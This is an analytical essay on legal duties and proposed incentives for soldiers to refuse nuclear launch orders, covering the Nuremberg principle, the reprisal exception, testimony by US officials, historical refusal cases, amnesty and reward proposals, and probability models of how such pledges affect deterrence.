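Automatic launch takes the decision away from people who might refuse. Lawyers, former officials and an economist have instead argued for giving soldiers and officers a reason to refuse. The oldest reason is that a soldier who carries out certain orders commits a crime. Some newer proposals add a public promise of money, immunity, asylum or honour for people who refuse to carry out a nuclear launch.

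### Manifestly unlawful orders

The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, did not accept superior orders as a defence, though judges could consider them in sentencing. Colangelo (2018), in *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders*, derives a duty to disobey from this rule. If a soldier can go to prison for obeying an illegal order, the law must allow him to refuse it, and it obliges him to.

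This duty arises only when any reasonable person in the soldier's position would recognise the order as illegal. The statute of the International Criminal Court and American military law both set this standard, usually called "manifestly unlawful". The Pentagon's manual gives the examples of firing on shipwrecked sailors and killing defenceless prisoners. *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation*, a column in Deccan Herald, describes bombing a house that may contain insurgents as not clearly illegal. Colangelo accepts the high bar because an army could not function if soldiers second-guessed every debatable order.

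He does not claim that all nuclear strikes are illegal. The International Court of Justice declined to say so in 1996, and left open the case of a state whose survival was at stake. His argument concerns strikes near civilians:

1. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to avoid suffering that serves no military purpose.
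2. A nuclear weapon used near civilians does far more harm than a conventional one, because of its blast and radiation and because rescuers could hardly reach the survivors.
3. If a conventional weapon could achieve the same military objective, the extra harm gains nothing.
4. An order to use the nuclear weapon anyway may therefore be manifestly illegal, and anyone who knows the facts would have a duty to refuse it.

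The fourth step is the weakest, because whether a conventional bomb could destroy a buried command post is a technical question on which competent officers might disagree. Colangelo himself says that an order is not manifestly illegal if the soldier has to weigh the particular situation to judge its legality. Military lawyers also review American war plans in advance. *An International Tribunal for the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Colangelo and Hayes, 2019) quotes Michael Smidt, a senior lawyer at Strategic Command until 2017, who said that a pilot would have to believe he understood the facts or the law better than the president, the commanders and their lawyers. Colangelo's rule would give clear guidance in an extreme case, such as an order to destroy a city to hit one barracks, but much less guidance in the cases that planners have prepared for.

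### The exception for reprisals

Retaliation has a possible legal excuse that first use lacks. The doctrine of belligerent reprisal allows a state to break a rule of war to make an enemy stop breaking the rules, but not to punish it. The enemy must have committed a serious violation first, peaceful measures must have failed or be impossible, and the response must be proportionate. Colangelo concludes that the doctrine might justify an otherwise manifestly illegal nuclear strike if the state had suffered an illegal nuclear attack and conventional weapons could not make the attacker stop. It might justify such a strike even if it killed civilians, though lawyers dispute this.

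The exception does not cover all retaliation. Gregory Kavka imagined a ruined country taking revenge, which would not qualify because it would punish the attacker without stopping anything. David Lewis had in mind a counterattack that might qualify because it might destroy the enemy's remaining weapons or help end the war. A missile crew could not tell which kind of attack it had been ordered to carry out.

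Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, wants the United States to give up reprisals against civilians. He would aim nuclear weapons only at military forces and leaders, and only where conventional weapons would not work. He argues that this would strengthen deterrence, because adversaries would have less reason to expect American officers to disobey. That is plausible for officers whose doubts are legal, but the change would not reassure anyone who, like the British defence secretary Denis Healey, would not have retaliated in any case.

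The duty also depends on what a person knows. Colangelo thinks a submariner who receives only a target's coordinates should not be liable, because he cannot judge whether the strike is illegal. Colangelo calls it an abdication of duty for commanders to withhold this information from crews, but this is normal practice. Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, told a parliamentary committee in 2019 that the captain of a British submarine ordered to fire a single missile would not know where it was going but would be legally responsible for it.

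As a result, the people with the clearest duty to refuse may not be those best placed to stop a launch. Senior American officers who advise the president know the targets and can consult lawyers. But if Bruce Blair and Knight-Boyle are right, a launch order does not need those officers' approval to reach the crews. The crews can withhold their launch votes, but they know too little for the law to require them to do so.

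### What the generals said in 2017

In July 2017, a questioner at a security conference asked Admiral Scott Swift, commander of the US Pacific Fleet, whether he would carry out an order from President Trump to launch a nuclear attack on China. Swift said he would, because every member of the armed forces swears to obey the president. Colangelo (2017), in *Would the Military Really Have to Obey a Trump Command*, replied that the oath does not extend to illegal orders.

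That summer Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". In November the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first hearing on nuclear launch authority by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976, published as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). Robert Kehler, who had run Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, testified that the military must refuse an illegal order, including a presidential order for a nuclear first strike that failed the test of proportionality. He said that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have told the president, "I am not ready to proceed." When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

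Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said that if a commander refused to launch, the president could tell the defence secretary to order the commander to do it. If the commander still refused, the president could replace either of them, though McKeon thought this would be a constitutional crisis. If each commander had an independent 60 per cent chance of refusing, and the president was willing to try three of them, all three would refuse only about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Refusal might help mainly by causing delay, since each dismissal would take time and bring more people into the argument.

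Peter Feaver, who also testified, distinguished between cases when the military wakes the president and cases when the president wakes the military. In the first, an attack seems to be under way and the president has minutes to decide, and Feaver expected the system to carry out his order. In the second, the president wants to start something and needs the cooperation of many people who would ask him why. Kehler similarly said that if sensors warned of an attack, officers would turn to a "playbook" of options that lawyers had already approved, so he expected legal objections to matter mainly when there was time to raise them.

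Neither Kehler nor McKeon could state the precise legal standard for judging proportionality. Kehler added that crews cannot make that judgement. He had spent much of his early career in launch control centres, where he could not know whether a target was legal and relied on the people above him. Senator Marco Rubio feared that officers might start to disobey any order they disagreed with, and warned against "bunker lawyers" up and down the chain of command.

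Four days later, at the 2017 Halifax International Security Forum, General John Hyten, who then ran Strategic Command, said he would tell the president if an order was illegal. The president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options together. "It's not that complicated," he said. His account assumes that the president accepts the advice, and he did not say what he would do if the president repeated the order.

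### Harold Hering's question

Major Harold Hering, a decorated rescue helicopter pilot who had served in Southeast Asia, volunteered for missile duty. During his training in California, he asked what safeguards would prevent an unlawful launch order, for example from a president who had "gone berserk" or from foreign agents who had broken into the command system. The Air Force removed him from the course about six days before it ended.

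The Air Force told Hering that a missile officer did not need to know this. In January 1975 a review board recommended his discharge. General Russell Dougherty, the head of Strategic Air Command, examined the record and later explained his decision in a statement that Colangelo and Hayes quote. Hering had said several times that he would turn his key, but each time with a condition: if he thought the order was legal, if the circumstances called for a launch, if he was convinced it was a moral necessity. Dougherty believed the country was entitled to "a disciplined response to authority, not a personal debate".

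Colangelo and Hayes call Hering a true "nuclear refusenik", but he never received a launch order to refuse. The law already required one of his conditions, that an order be legal. Dougherty's objection was stronger against the other conditions, since a crew member who will launch only if he personally finds it necessary has taken over the president's decision. The case also suggests why outsiders know little about how many officers would refuse. An officer who admits doubts in training loses his post, so the others have a reason to keep quiet.

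Hering told Colangelo in 2017 that informed crews would have made the American deterrent more credible, because they could have settled their doubts beforehand instead of "wrestling with the issue when an order came down". His argument holds if the information would have reassured them, but the true answer to his question was that no subordinate could overrule the president, which might have made some officers more doubtful.

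The law played little part in the other two American cases that Colangelo and Hayes collected. Michael Roach, a young army engineer in South Korea in 1968, handled nuclear mines meant to stop a North Korean invasion. One of the planned sites was in Uijongbu, a city of about 100,000 people. He sent many complaints up the chain of command, mostly about plans drawn up when the area was open rice fields, and his superiors threatened him with a court martial. In the second case, John Bordne says his missile crew on Okinawa received a launch order in October 1962 that did not match its alert level, and held off until a cancellation arrived. He told the researchers that "legality was of no concern." Other veterans dispute his account of the incident.

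### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have reportedly tried twice to limit an unstable president's control of nuclear weapons. In August 1974, shortly before Richard Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger is said to have told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. The story rests heavily on Schlesinger's own account, and the historian Stanley Kutler doubted it in his article "The Imaginings of James R. Schlesinger".

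The second case came in January 2021, after Trump lost the election and his supporters stormed the Capitol. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told commanders to consult him before acting if Trump tried to order a nuclear or conventional attack. Sagan counts this among the reasons Trump failed to escape the restraints around him.

Neither man had a right to withhold consent. McKeon had pointed out at the 2017 hearing that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs is not in the chain of command. Milley later told Congress that he had only reminded officers of the normal procedure, in which the chairman helps advise the president. That would have been within the rules, but if he expected officers to wait for his approval, he was adding a veto that no law had given him. As far as anyone knows, neither president gave an order that would have tested these instructions.

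An informal check of this kind could still work better than a refusal further down the chain of command, because it could stop an order before the Pentagon's command centre sent it to the crews. But it would depend entirely on who held the office. Modern Diplomacy's *The Ultimate Test of Illegal Orders* (2025) warns that a president's defence secretary or Joint Chiefs chairman might become "part of the problem", and suggests giving the most senior officers more formal authority over such decisions. The rules would then require their consent, rather than leaving them to improvise an objection.

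### Troops' views and the lawmakers' video

Most American troops know that they should not obey every order. Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), an article by the researchers who ran the survey, reports the answers 818 active-duty service members gave in June 2025. Only 9 per cent said they would "obey any order", another 9 per cent did not know, and 2 per cent had no comment.

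Troops who know about the duty may still not act on it. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory behind the survey, said that whether troops would disobey was "a murkier question". Suppose 80 per cent of missile officers understand the duty, 30 per cent of those would recognise an illegal launch order, and half of those would refuse it. Then 12 per cent of officers would refuse (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5). If officers decided independently, a Minuteman squadron, which needs votes from two of its five crews, would still launch about 99 per cent of the time.

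The duty became a political dispute that November, when six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or intelligence agencies released a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders. The six included Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin. Trump called this seditious, and the Pentagon opened a review of Kelly, a retired navy captain. Slotkin said serving troops had told her they were worried about their liability for actions such as the American strikes on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean.

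The video was legally correct. Its critics were more persuasive in arguing that troops would find it hard to act on, since the lawmakers did not name an order they considered illegal, and a soldier who guesses wrong can face a court martial. Modern Diplomacy acknowledges that the dispute was not about nuclear weapons. Still, a missile officer following the dispute could have learned that even a senator took a risk by repeating the rule in public.

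### A tribunal and a place of refuge

To give such officers a stronger legal basis for refusing to launch, Colangelo and Hayes propose an international tribunal for the use of nuclear weapons, which the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons could create. It would try people for aggression, war crimes, crimes against humanity and ecocide (large-scale destruction of the environment). Its statute would include Colangelo's rule that using a nuclear weapon near civilians is a crime if a conventional one would do. The tribunal could also advise in advance on which strikes would be illegal and how much commanders must tell their crews.

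Under the proposal, officers who launched illegally might face trial, and a ruling by the tribunal could give non-nuclear states grounds to offer sanctuary to those who refused to launch.

Colangelo and Hayes largely concede that the prospect of a trial would not deter someone already risking the destruction of his own country in an all-out war, but they think it might matter in a limited one, when commanders expect to survive. A harder problem is that the nuclear states reject the treaty and would probably reject the tribunal. They reply that any state may prosecute the worst international crimes wherever they happen, a principle called universal jurisdiction, and that states may therefore do so jointly. Even if that is right in law, the tribunal could not arrest an officer who stayed in his own country.

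In 2018 Colangelo allowed that some nuclear retaliation might be excusable as a reprisal, but in the later article he and Hayes write that an officer could argue for a legal obligation to refuse "in almost any conceivable nuclear war". On that reading, states offering refuge would shelter people who refused to retaliate as well as those who refused to strike first.

### Promises to the other side's soldiers

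An officer who rightly refuses to launch usually gains nothing. In Bordne's account, his launch officer told the crew that they would probably be shot for a wrong decision, whether they launched or refused, and that if they got it right, "nothing would be said". Several governments and writers have tried to change these incentives for an enemy's forces.

On 17 March 2003, three days before the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush warned Iraqi personnel in a televised address not to obey any command to use weapons of mass destruction. He said that the United States would prosecute war crimes and would not accept following orders as a defence, which implied that it would leave alone those who refused. We cannot judge from this case whether such warnings work, because Iraq turned out to have no such weapons ready to use.

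Four days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's defence ministry promised Russian soldiers a full amnesty and 5 million rubles, then worth about $48,000, if they surrendered (Defense One's *Ukraine Offers to Pay Russians Who Surrender* (2022)). They were to carry a white flag and say the code word "million".

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Make Desertion Fast*, thought this was a good idea but a poor offer. He proposed that the European Union give every Russian deserter $100,000 and citizenship. Even if all roughly 200,000 Russian troops in the area accepted, the plan would cost $20 billion, less than a fifth of what Germany was planning to spend on defence. He suggested paying the first 10,000 deserters up to a million dollars each, because they would run the greatest risk.

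Thomas Grant, who had advised the US State Department on arms control until 2021, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. In early March 2022, days after Vladimir Putin had put his nuclear forces on special alert, Grant published *Putin Could Start a Nuclear War* in 19FortyFive. He feared that Putin, facing defeat in Ukraine, might choose nuclear war. Grant proposed that "we", apparently the United States and its allies, declare an amnesty for the people who would have to carry out a Russian launch order. If they refused, they would be immune from sanctions and from prosecution over the war, but Grant did not propose paying them. The amnesty would exclude Putin and his close associates, except any associates he needed for a launch.

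Stanislav Petrov's rewards came from private groups, long after the event. The Association of World Citizens, a peace organisation, gave him a trophy and $1,000 in 2004, and in 2013 he received the Dresden Prize, worth 25,000 euros. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave $50,000 to Vasili Arkhipov's family in 2017 and the same sum to Petrov's in 2018, after his death.

| Offer | Who promises, and to whom | For doing what | Reward | Announced beforehand? |
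|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bush's warning** | United States to Iraqi forces | Refusing to use weapons of mass destruction | No prosecution (implied) | Yes |
| **Ukraine's offer** | Ukraine to Russian soldiers | Surrendering | Amnesty and 5 million rubles | Yes |
| **Caplan's proposal** | European Union to Russian soldiers | Deserting | $100,000 and citizenship | It would be |
| **Grant's proposal** | Probably the United States and its allies, to Russians in the launch chain | Refusing an order to launch | Immunity from prosecution and sanctions | It would be |
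| **Colangelo and Hayes' proposal** | Non-nuclear states to any state's nuclear personnel | Refusing an order that is probably manifestly illegal | Sanctuary | It would be |
| **Petrov's prizes** | Private groups to one man | Judging a warning false | Money and honour | No |

A reward can influence a decision only if the person expects it. Petrov could not have expected one in 1983, so his prizes are not evidence that money encourages restraint. The prizes might encourage later officers slightly, by showing that strangers will honour someone who does what he did, but an officer would have to be willing to wait decades for that recognition.

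Grant's wording does not distinguish first use from retaliation. His reasons concern a war that Putin might start, but the immunity would go to anyone who refused "an order to launch", including a Russian officer who refused to answer a real American nuclear attack. *Manifestly Unlawful* (2023), an article in *International Law Studies*, avoids most of this problem by naming a target. It advises Russian commanders to refuse any order for a nuclear strike on Ukraine, whether against a city, at sea or on a remote part of the battlefield. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a strike on it would almost certainly be first use.

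Grant could have limited his amnesty in the same way, but that would have put more risk on an officer who could not tell which kind of order he had received. If he refused and later learned that his country had been under nuclear attack, he would have earned nothing. A fairer rule would reward a refusal if the officer reasonably believed he was being asked to strike first, but it would be harder to apply. The effect of any version on the likelihood of a nuclear attack also depends on how the officer's own leaders and their adversaries respond to it.

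### Whether an officer could collect

Caplan considered Ukraine's offer from a Russian soldier's point of view. The soldier must escape his own army, which may shoot him for desertion, and then surrender without being killed by the Ukrainians. If Russia wins, he probably faces a firing squad. If Ukraine survives, it may not pay him, or a peace settlement may send him home, as the Allies sent many Soviet citizens home against their will after the Second World War. Caplan at first also thought that deserters would go to prison, but a Russian speaker told him this was a mistranslation.

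Someone in a launch chain is in a worse position because he cannot walk from a guarded bunker to the enemy's lines, and his own government will reach him long before he could collect any reward. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that his government will fall soon after he refuses, a 50 per cent chance that he will live to see it, and a 60 per cent chance that the promised money will then arrive. His chance of collecting is 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6), so a reward of $100,000 is worth $9,000 to him on average, against a 70 per cent chance that the government survives and punishes him. Even a million dollars would persuade few people. Bomber crews are a partial exception, because they could fly to a foreign airfield.

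Immunity has one advantage over money, because an officer would need it mainly if his side lost, which is also when the other side could provide it. But an officer commits no crime by refusing to launch, so he would need immunity only for other things he had done. It might tempt the commander of a unit that had already fired conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. It would offer little beyond freedom from sanctions to a silo officer who had spent the war underground. For him, Grant's proposal would work mostly as Bush's warning did, by reminding him of what might happen if he obeyed.

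### Whether the promise would be kept

Once an officer has refused to launch, the state that promised a reward has what it wanted and less reason to pay. A threat to retaliate has a similar problem, since it must also be carried out after its purpose has passed. But paying a reward is cheap, whereas retaliation could be suicidal, and a government that cheated the first officer would have trouble persuading the next. Caplan rated the European Union's word as "solid silver", but thought only a fool would trust Russia to pay. A government that made such a promise might still anger its voters. Grant called leniency towards the Russian military abhorrent, and recommended it only because the alternative might be nuclear war.

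Immunity is harder to guarantee than money, because no single government controls it. Under universal jurisdiction, any state could prosecute a Russian officer for war crimes. An American amnesty would not bind Ukraine, which would have the strongest reason to prosecute. To be believable, the offer would need Ukraine's agreement and preferably that of other states where the officer might want to live.

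The officer would also have to prove what he did. Petrov's story stayed secret for about ten years, veterans still dispute Bordne's, and Arkhipov's family received its award for an act that historians cannot confirm. A state that prevented its own launch would have a strong reason to deny that anyone had ordered one. The promiser would pay almost nobody if it insisted on strong evidence, but accepting weak evidence would invite claims from people who had never received an order. The promiser would also have to decide whether to reward an officer who refused but whose missiles flew anyway because other crews voted to launch.

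### Who protects the family

None of these proposals covers relatives in much detail. Ukraine told Russian soldiers to go and hug their families, but those families were in Russia. Caplan proposed citizenship for the deserter without mentioning a spouse or children, and neither Grant nor Colangelo and Hayes discussed relatives. An officer who moved his family abroad beforehand might reveal his intentions, and one who waited for the launch order would be too late to move them.

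In August 2023 Maksim Kuzminov, a Russian helicopter pilot, flew his aircraft to Ukraine after months of contact with Ukrainian intelligence. Ukrainian officials said that they had got his family out of Russia first and that he would receive about $500,000. Six months later gunmen killed him in Spain. His case suggests that a government can keep a large promise to one defector if it can plan with him in secret, even if it cannot protect him afterwards. A launch officer would not have months to prepare, because he would not know when, or whether, an order would come.

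The officer's own government could solve most of these problems. It would know whether he had refused, could protect his family, and would not need to smuggle him anywhere. It could, for example, promise not to punish crew members who refused an order because they honestly and reasonably believed it was illegal. But Dougherty discharged Hering for placing that and other conditions on his obedience, and at the 2017 hearing McKeon said that the system was designed to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant that decision.

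## Whether rewarding disobedience makes a first strike more likely

A pledge to reward people who refuse to launch might prevent a nuclear war over a false alarm. It might also encourage an adversary to attack in the belief that nobody would retaliate. The argument that it would do so has four premises:

1. The pledge makes people in the launch chain more likely to refuse.
2. Their refusals lower the chance of retaliation after a real attack.
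3. Adversaries notice, and lower their estimate of that chance.
4. For some adversary in some crisis, the lower estimate makes a first strike worthwhile.

If all four are true, the pledge would cause some first strikes. It could still make nuclear war less likely overall, because it might prevent launches on false alarms and make adversaries less afraid of being attacked.

### The argument over praising Petrov

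An early version of the argument was about honouring Stanislav Petrov, since honour is also a reward. In September 2008, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky (2008), *Raised in Technophilia*, an essay about attitudes to technology now on LessWrong, mentioned Petrov Day, a yearly celebration of his decision to report an alarm as false. Another commenter, signing as steven, worried that "praising nuclear non-retaliators" could make future attacks more likely by weakening mutual assured destruction.

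A reader called Cyan2 replied that people praise Petrov for good inference. Petrov saw that five missiles pointed to a malfunction, and Cyan2 was willing to bet that he would have retaliated if the computer had shown hundreds. (Petrov had no missiles to fire, so the bet should be that he would have confirmed the attack.) Years later another reader, PetjaY, added that Petrov had probably just wanted to be surer that there was something to retaliate for. This is a good answer to the second premise, because an officer who can tell a false alarm from an attack does not make retaliation less likely.

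The answer works only if people praise Petrov for inferring that the alarm was false. When the argument came up again on LessWrong in 2019, one participant said Petrov's decision was right but had arguably raised the risk of an attack, because disregarding the alert showed he would not retaliate. Others pointed out that he did not control the launch. But the organiser of that year's celebration thought Petrov had not known whether the alarm was false and had not wanted to destroy the world. Anyone who admires him for that reason is admiring a willingness not to retaliate.

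Kluth (2022) gave newspaper readers a similar version in *If Putin orders a nuke, will his generals obey?*, writing that Petrov had orders to launch the retaliatory strike immediately and saved the world by disobeying. Petrov had no such orders. An adversary who believed this account might conclude that Soviet officers would not retaliate, but nothing in the real case supports that conclusion.

A few prizes for a retired officer are unlikely to change any government's estimate of how likely retaliation is. A nuclear state's standing pledge to reward its own crews for disobedience would be much more likely to do so.

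### Whether a pledge would change what officers do

The 2025 survey of 818 American troops provides some evidence for the first premise. Air Force Times reports that 69 per cent of those asked without preparation said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a city, compared with 56 per cent of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. A few minutes' thought seems to have changed many people's answers. But answering a survey is much easier than disobeying an order, and the researchers tested the effect of reminding troops of a duty, not of rewarding them.

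An American offer during the Korean War is a closer test of whether money encourages disobedience. In April 1953 American bombers dropped more than a million leaflets promising $50,000 and asylum to any pilot who delivered a MiG-15, then the best Soviet fighter, and another $50,000 to the first who did. Nobody had accepted by the armistice in July. That September a North Korean pilot, No Kum-Sok, landed a MiG-15 in South Korea, but he had never heard of the offer. He later explained that the leaflets had fallen on North Korean bases while the pilots were in Manchuria, that pilots would not have trusted the offer anyway, and that few knew what a dollar could buy. He thought a guarantee of freedom and a job in America would have been more tempting.

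A foreign government would have similar trouble with launch officers, so the first premise is more plausible if the officers' own government makes the pledge.

### How many people have to refuse

The second premise holds mainly for refusals to retaliate, and even then the effect depends on how many other people can launch weapons without the person who refuses.

Suppose ten crews each control some missiles, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing to retaliate. The chance that all ten would refuse is only 1 in 1,024 (0.5^10).

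| Number of crews needed to retaliate | Chance that at least that many fire |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99.9% |
| 3 of 10 | 94.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 62.3% |
| All 10 | 0.1% |

If one crew's missiles would do enough damage to deter an attack, even this extraordinary level of refusal would hardly matter. An officer through whom every launch order must pass could matter far more, because refusing half the time would halve the chance of any launch. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so a pledge that swayed its commander would affect deterrence much more than one that swayed a Minuteman officer, whom other crews can outvote.

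Refusals could also make retaliation smaller without preventing it. In the earlier formula, an attack is worthwhile when the perceived chance of retaliation is below (G + C) / (G + L), where G is the attacker's gain, L is the damage from retaliation and C is what the attacker expects to lose by waiting. With G = 1 and C = 0, halving L from 99 to about 49 raises this threshold only from 1 to 2 per cent. But when C is 49, the same halving raises it from 50 to 100 per cent, so an attack is worthwhile for an adversary with any doubt about retaliation. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the first warheads to hit a country's largest cities would do more damage than later ones.

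#### Stopping the use of one weapon

The first use of a single weapon is easier to stop than a massive retaliation, because it may depend on a long series of people who must all cooperate. Kluth pointed out in 2022 that Russia's tactical warheads were in storage. Before Vladimir Putin could use one, dozens of officers would have to approve or relay the order, and others would have to move the warhead and mount it on a missile.

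Suppose an order needs 20 people to cooperate, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The order would succeed about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). If a pledge raised each person's chance of refusing to 10 per cent, the order would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. The same change would make no practical difference to ten crews retaliating separately, since the chance of all ten refusing would still be one in ten billion.

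Leaders can replace people who refuse. If Putin could try three separate teams of 20, at least one would carry out the order about 74 per cent of the time without the pledge and 32 per cent with it. A leader planning first use usually has time to look for replacements, though each attempt gives foreign intelligence agencies and his own generals more time to react. After a nuclear attack on his country, he might have no time to replace anyone.

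#### Voting rules and shared reasons to refuse

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, examines the same trade-off for an imaginary alliance that owns its weapons jointly and votes on whether to retaliate. Each member has one probability of voting to retaliate after a real attack and another of doing so after a false alarm. If there are n members with equal votes, each has a probability r of voting to retaliate, and the rule requires k votes, the chance of retaliation is the sum, for every number j from k to n, of

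(n choose j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(n − j)

The same arithmetic applies to crews. Suppose there are four crews, and a pledge lowers each crew's chance of voting to launch from 80 to 70 per cent after a real attack and from 10 to 5 per cent after a false alarm.

| Votes needed | Launch after a real attack, without and with the pledge | Launch after a false alarm, without and with the pledge |
|---|---|---|
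| 1 of 4 | 99.8%, 99.2% | 34.4%, 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 97.3%, 91.6% | 5.2%, 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 81.9%, 65.2% | 0.4%, 0.05% |
| 4 of 4 | 41.0%, 24.0% | 0.01%, below 0.001% |

If two votes are needed to launch, the pledge prevents nearly three-quarters of mistaken launches but lowers the chance of retaliating against a real attack by about six percentage points. If all four are needed, mistaken launches are already very rare, and the pledge mainly weakens retaliation. In Aambø's own simulations of four-member alliances, equal votes gave the best balance, usually with a majority needed to retaliate, and giving one member the whole decision gave the worst.

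Aambø assumes that members decide independently, and admits that this is highly unlikely. Correlated decisions can make a unanimous refusal much more likely. In the example of ten crews that each refuse half the time, there might be a 20 per cent chance that something, such as a rumour that the president has gone mad, makes all of them refuse together. If each crew otherwise refuses independently 37.5 per cent of the time, its overall chance of refusing is still one half, but the chance that all ten refuse rises from about one in 1,000 to one in five.

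A public pledge to reward disobedience could lead many crews to refuse together, because every crew would hear it. Refusal can also spread from one crew to another. Air Force Times cites research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found that when some troops disobey illegal orders, others find the courage to disobey more easily. Such refusals could help stop a first strike ordered in peacetime. After a real attack, the crews would share a strong reason to fire, so refusals might be rarer than a peacetime survey suggests.

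### What an adversary would conclude

A pledge to reward disobedience can only influence officers who have heard of it, and if thousands of them hear of it, the adversary almost certainly will too. The adversary cannot know how many officers would act on the pledge, and might dismiss it as a gesture or take it as a sign that the state doubts its own crews.

Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Bluff* warns that adversaries could see some proposed ethical limits on nuclear retaliation as a sign that the threat to retaliate is a bluff, which would make nuclear use more likely. The argument is strongest against a government that regards any nuclear use as immoral, because a leader who will never give the order can reduce the chance of retaliation to zero, while a few reluctant crews cannot. The article also maintains that the United States does not need to launch promptly, because enough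 of its forces would survive to retaliate. If so, a pledge that made officers slower to believe a warning would do little to weaken deterrence.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which AI language models played opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. One model, GPT-5.2, became known for passivity, and its opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond aggressively. This fits the fourth premise and is some evidence that restraint can invite attack, but it is weak evidence about governments. Nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone in the tournament. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The passive player also made its own decisions, so its opponents did not have to guess whether subordinates would obey.

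### A break-even calculation

Suppose a false alarm leads to a launch decision once in 50 years, and a pledge cuts the chance of a launch then from 10 to 5 per cent. The pledge prevents 0.001 wars a year (0.02 × 0.05), or one every 1,000 years. Suppose it also lowers an adversary's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 95 to 85 per cent. If a war started by a false alarm is as bad as one started by an adversary's first strike, the pledge does more good than harm as long as that lower estimate causes fewer than one extra first strike per 1,000 years.

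The adversary's lower estimate matters only in a crisis whose threshold is between 85 and 95 per cent. If the threshold is lower, he is deterred with or without the pledge, and if it is higher, he attacks either way. With G = 1 and L = 99, a threshold in this range requires C to be between 84 and 94. If being struck first would mean a loss of 140, as in the earlier example, he must be extremely afraid of attack, believing that there is a 60 to 67 per cent chance of being struck if he waits. If a crisis in which a first strike is thinkable happens once in 50 years, the pledge breaks even when one in 20 of those crises has a threshold in this range.

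The result depends heavily on the starting figures. If false alarms lead to a launch decision only once in 200 years, the pledge must cause fewer than one extra strike every 4,000 years. That lower rate of launch decisions might be closer to the truth if Pavel Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions in 1983. The historical record cannot be used to tell which rate is right, because even with a launch decision every 50 years and a 10 per cent chance of firing each time, there would be an 86 per cent chance of 75 years without a mistaken war.

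The risk also depends on the adversary's initial estimate of the chance of retaliation. If the pledge lowered that estimate from 55 to 45 per cent, it would be dangerous in crises where he saw a 31 to 39 per cent chance of being struck. That level of fear is more plausible, so a pledge is riskier for a state whose retaliation is already in doubt.

The calculation so far leaves out the pledge's effect on the adversary's fear of being struck. Suppose he puts the chance of a strike against him at about 64 per cent, so that C is 89 and the threshold for deterrence is 90 per cent. If his estimate of retaliation falls from 95 to 85 per cent, he should attack. But if he also hears that the other side's officers are protected from punishment for refusing to strike first, he might lower his estimate of the chance of being struck to 57 per cent. C would then be 80 and the threshold 81 per cent, so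 he would still be deterred. A fairly small reassurance would offset the 10-point loss of credibility, provided that he believed it.

### Seeming certain while being ready to refuse

Deterrence depends on the retaliation an adversary expects, so a state might want its officers to be ready to refuse a launch order but its enemies to be certain that it would retaliate.

LessWrong readers argued about this in 2020, after a hoax message tricked a member into taking down the site's front page in a Petrov Day game that represented a nuclear launch. One reader concluded that nobody should launch, whatever a message says. Another objected that an enemy who knew this would not be deterred. The first reader suggested that a state could say one thing in public and do another, but the critic answered that the enemy would know about the lie.

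That goes a little too far, because an enemy may suspect a bluff without being sure, and a small chance of retaliation is often enough to deter. Denis Healey apparently kept his unwillingness to retaliate secret while he was Britain's defence secretary. But he only had to keep quiet about his own intentions, whereas a secret instruction to crews would have to reach many people. If 100 people knew of it and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 63 per cent. A leak could also do more damage than an open announcement, because the adversary would wonder what else the state was hiding.

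Conversely, adversaries can expect refusals that would never happen. A discussion forum user once suggested, perhaps half in jest, that people who want to prevent nuclear war should get jobs in the launch chain and refuse every order. A reader replied that a reputation for planned non-retaliation might make war more likely. A few such recruits among many crews would probably not stop a launch, but a public movement to recruit them might make an adversary doubt that the state would retaliate.

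A state has no reason to conceal that its officers would refuse to act on a false alarm, unless they would also refuse to retaliate after a real attack.

### Pledges to the other side's officers

Thomas Grant proposed an amnesty for Russian officers in an article published by 19FortyFive. Such a pledge would lower the chance of Russian retaliation, which a government planning a first strike on Russia would also want. Russian leaders might therefore see it as preparation for an attack, especially if it came during a crisis and covered refusal of every launch order.

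Suppose a Russian leader sees a 20 per cent chance of a Western first strike. With the figures used before, C is 28 and his threshold is 29 per cent, so he is deterred if he believes the chance of Western retaliation is 50 per cent. If the pledge convinces him that the chance of a Western first strike is 40 per cent, C rises to 56 and his threshold to 57 per cent. The threshold is now above the 50 per cent chance of retaliation, so he should attack first. A pledge limited to orders to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine would be less alarming, because it would not affect Russia's ability to retaliate for a nuclear attack.

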